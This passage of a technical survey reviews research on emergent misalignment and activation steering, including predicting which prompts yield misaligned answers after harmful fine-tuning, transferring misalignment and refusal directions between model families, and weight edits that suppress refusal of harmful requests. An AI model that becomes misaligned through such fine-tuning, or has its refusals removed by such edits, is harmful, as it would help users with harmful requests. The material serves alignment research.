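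Nadaf also found that code and advice share a representation of a reckless speaker before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the unmodified model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. For each of four subjects, including code, the differences in activation formed a four-dimensional subspace. The average overlap between subspaces was 0.51, where 1 means identical and random subspaces score 0.0008. Since the answers were identical, their format could not have caused the differences. However, fine-tuning on code need not act mainly through this shared representation.

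### Misalignment falls with distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues also found that they could predict, before fine-tuning, which prompts would later produce the worst answers. They ran the base model on the harmful training prompts and averaged the activations to get a centre c. For a new prompt with activation h, they computed

distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

After fine-tuning, a judge model scored the answers to 822 chatbot prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil). The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20 and averaged the scores in each group. Answers tended to be less evil at greater distances, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation was only −0.07 in the base models, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

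These correlations overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because averaging within groups removes much of the variation. Li, Dai and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each setting, although the pattern appeared at many layers. For the advice datasets, nearby prompts tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness can't explain the result for insecure code, where it had no strong negative correlation with distance.

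Distance did not predict the effect of small changes in wording. When the researchers paraphrased a question or added random tokens to it, the misalignment score often changed a lot, but its correlation with distance was only between −0.23 and 0.07. Askin and colleagues looked at larger changes and found that misalignment carried over well to new subjects if the task stayed the same, but dropped sharply when the task changed, even between similar subjects.

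Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona, because base models prompted to act evil showed no such pattern, with an average correlation of −0.08. But the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and in Olmo the evil prompt produced as strong a correlation as fine-tuning did. A fine-tuned model could also have an evil persona that it adopts mainly on prompts like its training data. The distance result rules out only a persona that is equally active on all prompts.

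### Mapping a direction into another model family

To move a vector from model A to model B, researchers run both on the same texts and look for a matrix M and an offset b such that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A steering vector v is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels and the mapped vector is Mv. Researchers usually find M by ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large entries. M has millions of entries, so without the penalty many different matrices might fit the texts equally well.

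Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a direction from one model works in others, using four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, each from a different family. Syed fine-tuned all four on insecure code and took the mean difference between the fine-tuned and original activations at the last layer. Syed then subtracted each direction from the activations of the model it came from and, after mapping, from those of the other three. Syed measured "code spillover", the number of replies containing unrequested code or insecure programming patterns. The table shows how much this number fell, out of 115 replies.

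| Steered model | Qwen's direction | Gemma's direction | Llama's direction | Ministral's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 38 | 43 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemma | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama | 46 | 23 | 51 | 13 |
| Ministral | 25 | 20 | 0 | 38 |

Six of the 12 mapped directions had a substantial effect, and Gemma's direction worked better in Qwen than Qwen's own. Syed then repeated the tests with control directions of the same length, including a random one and one perpendicular to the direction being tested. In all six cases, the random direction had at least half the effect of the mapped one. But the controls had almost no effect compared with the models' own directions, except in Gemma, where one of four random directions failed the test.

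The mapped vectors changed behaviour, but mostly not because they pointed towards misalignment. Syed suggests that the target models are sensitive to disturbance in general. The vectors' length probably matters too, since a random vector did almost nothing in Llama at the length of Llama's own steering vector but worked at the length of a mapped one. The likely explanation is that the mapped vectors were longer, and that adding a long enough vector in nearly any direction can stop a model from habitually writing code.

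Code spillover is also a poor measure of misalignment, because a model can write unwanted code without being misaligned. A vector added at the last layer can only bias the output. Adding the directions to the original models had no effect in three of them and raised spillover from 4 to 14 replies in Qwen, so even a model's own direction was much better at turning the behaviour off than on.

Other behaviours have carried over between model families more convincingly. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) describe a direction by its cosine similarity with a model's activations on each of 300 fixed prompts, called anchors. To rebuild the direction in a new model, they multiply that model's activation on each anchor by the corresponding similarity and add up the results.

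Suppose, for example, that two anchors have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in another. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 with the anchors in the first model. In the second, it becomes 0.6 × (0, 1) + 0.8 × (−1, 0) = (−0.8, 0.6), which has the same similarities with that model's anchors.

Kim and Han averaged the descriptions from four families and rebuilt the directions in Mistral-7B. Raising the strength of the refusal direction from −5 to 5 increased the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on familiar prompts and by 43 and 46 points on two other benchmarks. A random vector had almost no effect. Directions for the same behaviour had an average similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between these four and Gemma. The method needs no labelled examples from the new model to rebuild a direction, but Kim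 and Han chose each model's layer by how well its directions agreed with those of other families, and measuring that agreement does require them.

Sadeghi and Becker mapped truthfulness and sentiment vectors between Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The mapped vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own mean-difference vector when both disturbed unrelated text equally. Mapped probes did better, keeping 81–91% of their above-chance accuracy. Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text.

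Syed's maps may have been worse still, because they came from only 115 prompts, while Sadeghi and Becker used 12,800 texts. The studies also differ in layer, model size and behaviour, so Syed's result does not rule out transferring misalignment directions between families. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) is a further sign that success depends on the pair of models, because mapping restored selective steering of emotions in some pairs but did not help in others. Transfer seems easier within one family. In *VERS* (2026), a mapped vector shortened the reasoning of Qwen3 models at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters. The reasoning vectors described earlier also kept part of their benefit in related models without any mapping.

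### Fine-tuning after steering

Developers can write some kinds of steering permanently into a model's weights. Let W be a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, and d a unit vector. The edit

W′ = W − a d(dᵀW)

removes the part of the output that lies along d when a = 1, and weakens it when a is between 0 and 1. Changing the minus to a plus amplifies that part instead. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, used such edits to suppress refusal and to shorten replies in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained the edited models further on ordinary data.

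The two training set-ups were supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the answers. The table gives averages over the five models.

| | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of a brief reply (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

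Glass and colleagues measure how much of the steering survives by dividing the remaining effect by the original effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit lowered refusals from 96% to 1%, and supervised fine-tuning then raised them to 51%, so the preserved share is (96 − 51) / (96 − 1), or 47%. On average, suppression of refusal lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF.

About 0.1% of the 262,144 supervised examples were refusals, so roughly 260 examples counteracted the edit. Little of the data counteracted short replies, and three of the five models kept giving them. RLHF isn't necessarily less likely to undo an edit, because the two set-ups also differed in their data, learning rate and number of steps.

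The training hardly reversed the edit to the weights, even where refusals returned. If E is the change made by the edit and U the change made by later training, the reversed fraction is

−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose the edit changes two weights from (4, 0) to (0, 0), so E = (−4, 0), and training then adds U = (0.02, 1). The reversed fraction is 0.08 / 16, or 0.5%, although training changed the weights noticeably. In the real models it was never more than 0.79%. Training did change the weights along d more than along random directions, but almost none of that change restored what the edit had removed.

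Both findings can be true because a behaviour can have more than one cause. In the earlier example, the model refuses when the sum of two components exceeds 1.5. Ablating the first component lowers the sum from 2 to 1, and the model complies. If fine-tuning then raises the second component to 1.6, the model refuses again, even though the first is still 0. Fine-tuning could also restore refusal by lowering the threshold in later layers. Glass and colleagues infer that the behaviour returned by some such route, but they did not trace it, and they measured only the matrices they had edited.

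In Nadaf's experiments, projecting the reckless-speaker subspace out of the activations at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice lowered misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Ablating the subspace only after training removed just 36% of the misalignment. Blocking the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have lost the ability to play a bad character at all.

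### What to retest after further training

A developer who steers a model and then trains it further has to test its behaviour again, because inspecting the weights would not have revealed that refusals had returned. Glass and colleagues recommend testing each model, since the share of refusal suppression that survived supervised fine-tuning ranged from 56% to below zero. It also helps to train an unsteered copy in the same way for comparison. In SOLAR-10.7B, the edit was probably still preventing some refusals after this training, because the refusal rate was 62% in the steered model and 79% in the unsteered one. Comparing the steered model only with the original rate of 60% would have suggested that the edit had lost all its effect.

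If the behaviour has returned, the old vector may not remove it again. In the example with two components, ablating the first component again has no effect because it is already 0. Glass and colleagues expect the same in their models but did not test it. A new vector could still work if the behaviour now depends on another direction. If both vectors failed, that would suggest that no single direction controls the behaviour any longer.

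The old vector is still worth trying, because a direction can change a lot and still work. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifted steadily during fine-tuning in all three models tested, especially early on. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from pretraining still steered OLMo-3 after each of three later training stages. The honesty direction described earlier also still worked in a model with emergent misalignment. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four to six refusal directions per model, found at different stages of training, still caused refusals in the final version.

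*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a more systematic check. After each round of training, it recomputes the refusal direction, measures its length and its cosine similarity to the original, and ablates it to see how much refusal depends on it. The search should not be limited to the old layer or token, because *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change where the direction appears. The original direction was still useful in a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical data, but the experimenters had to search that model for the new layer. Writing the direction into that layer lowered the score for one type of adversarial attack from 31 to 4.
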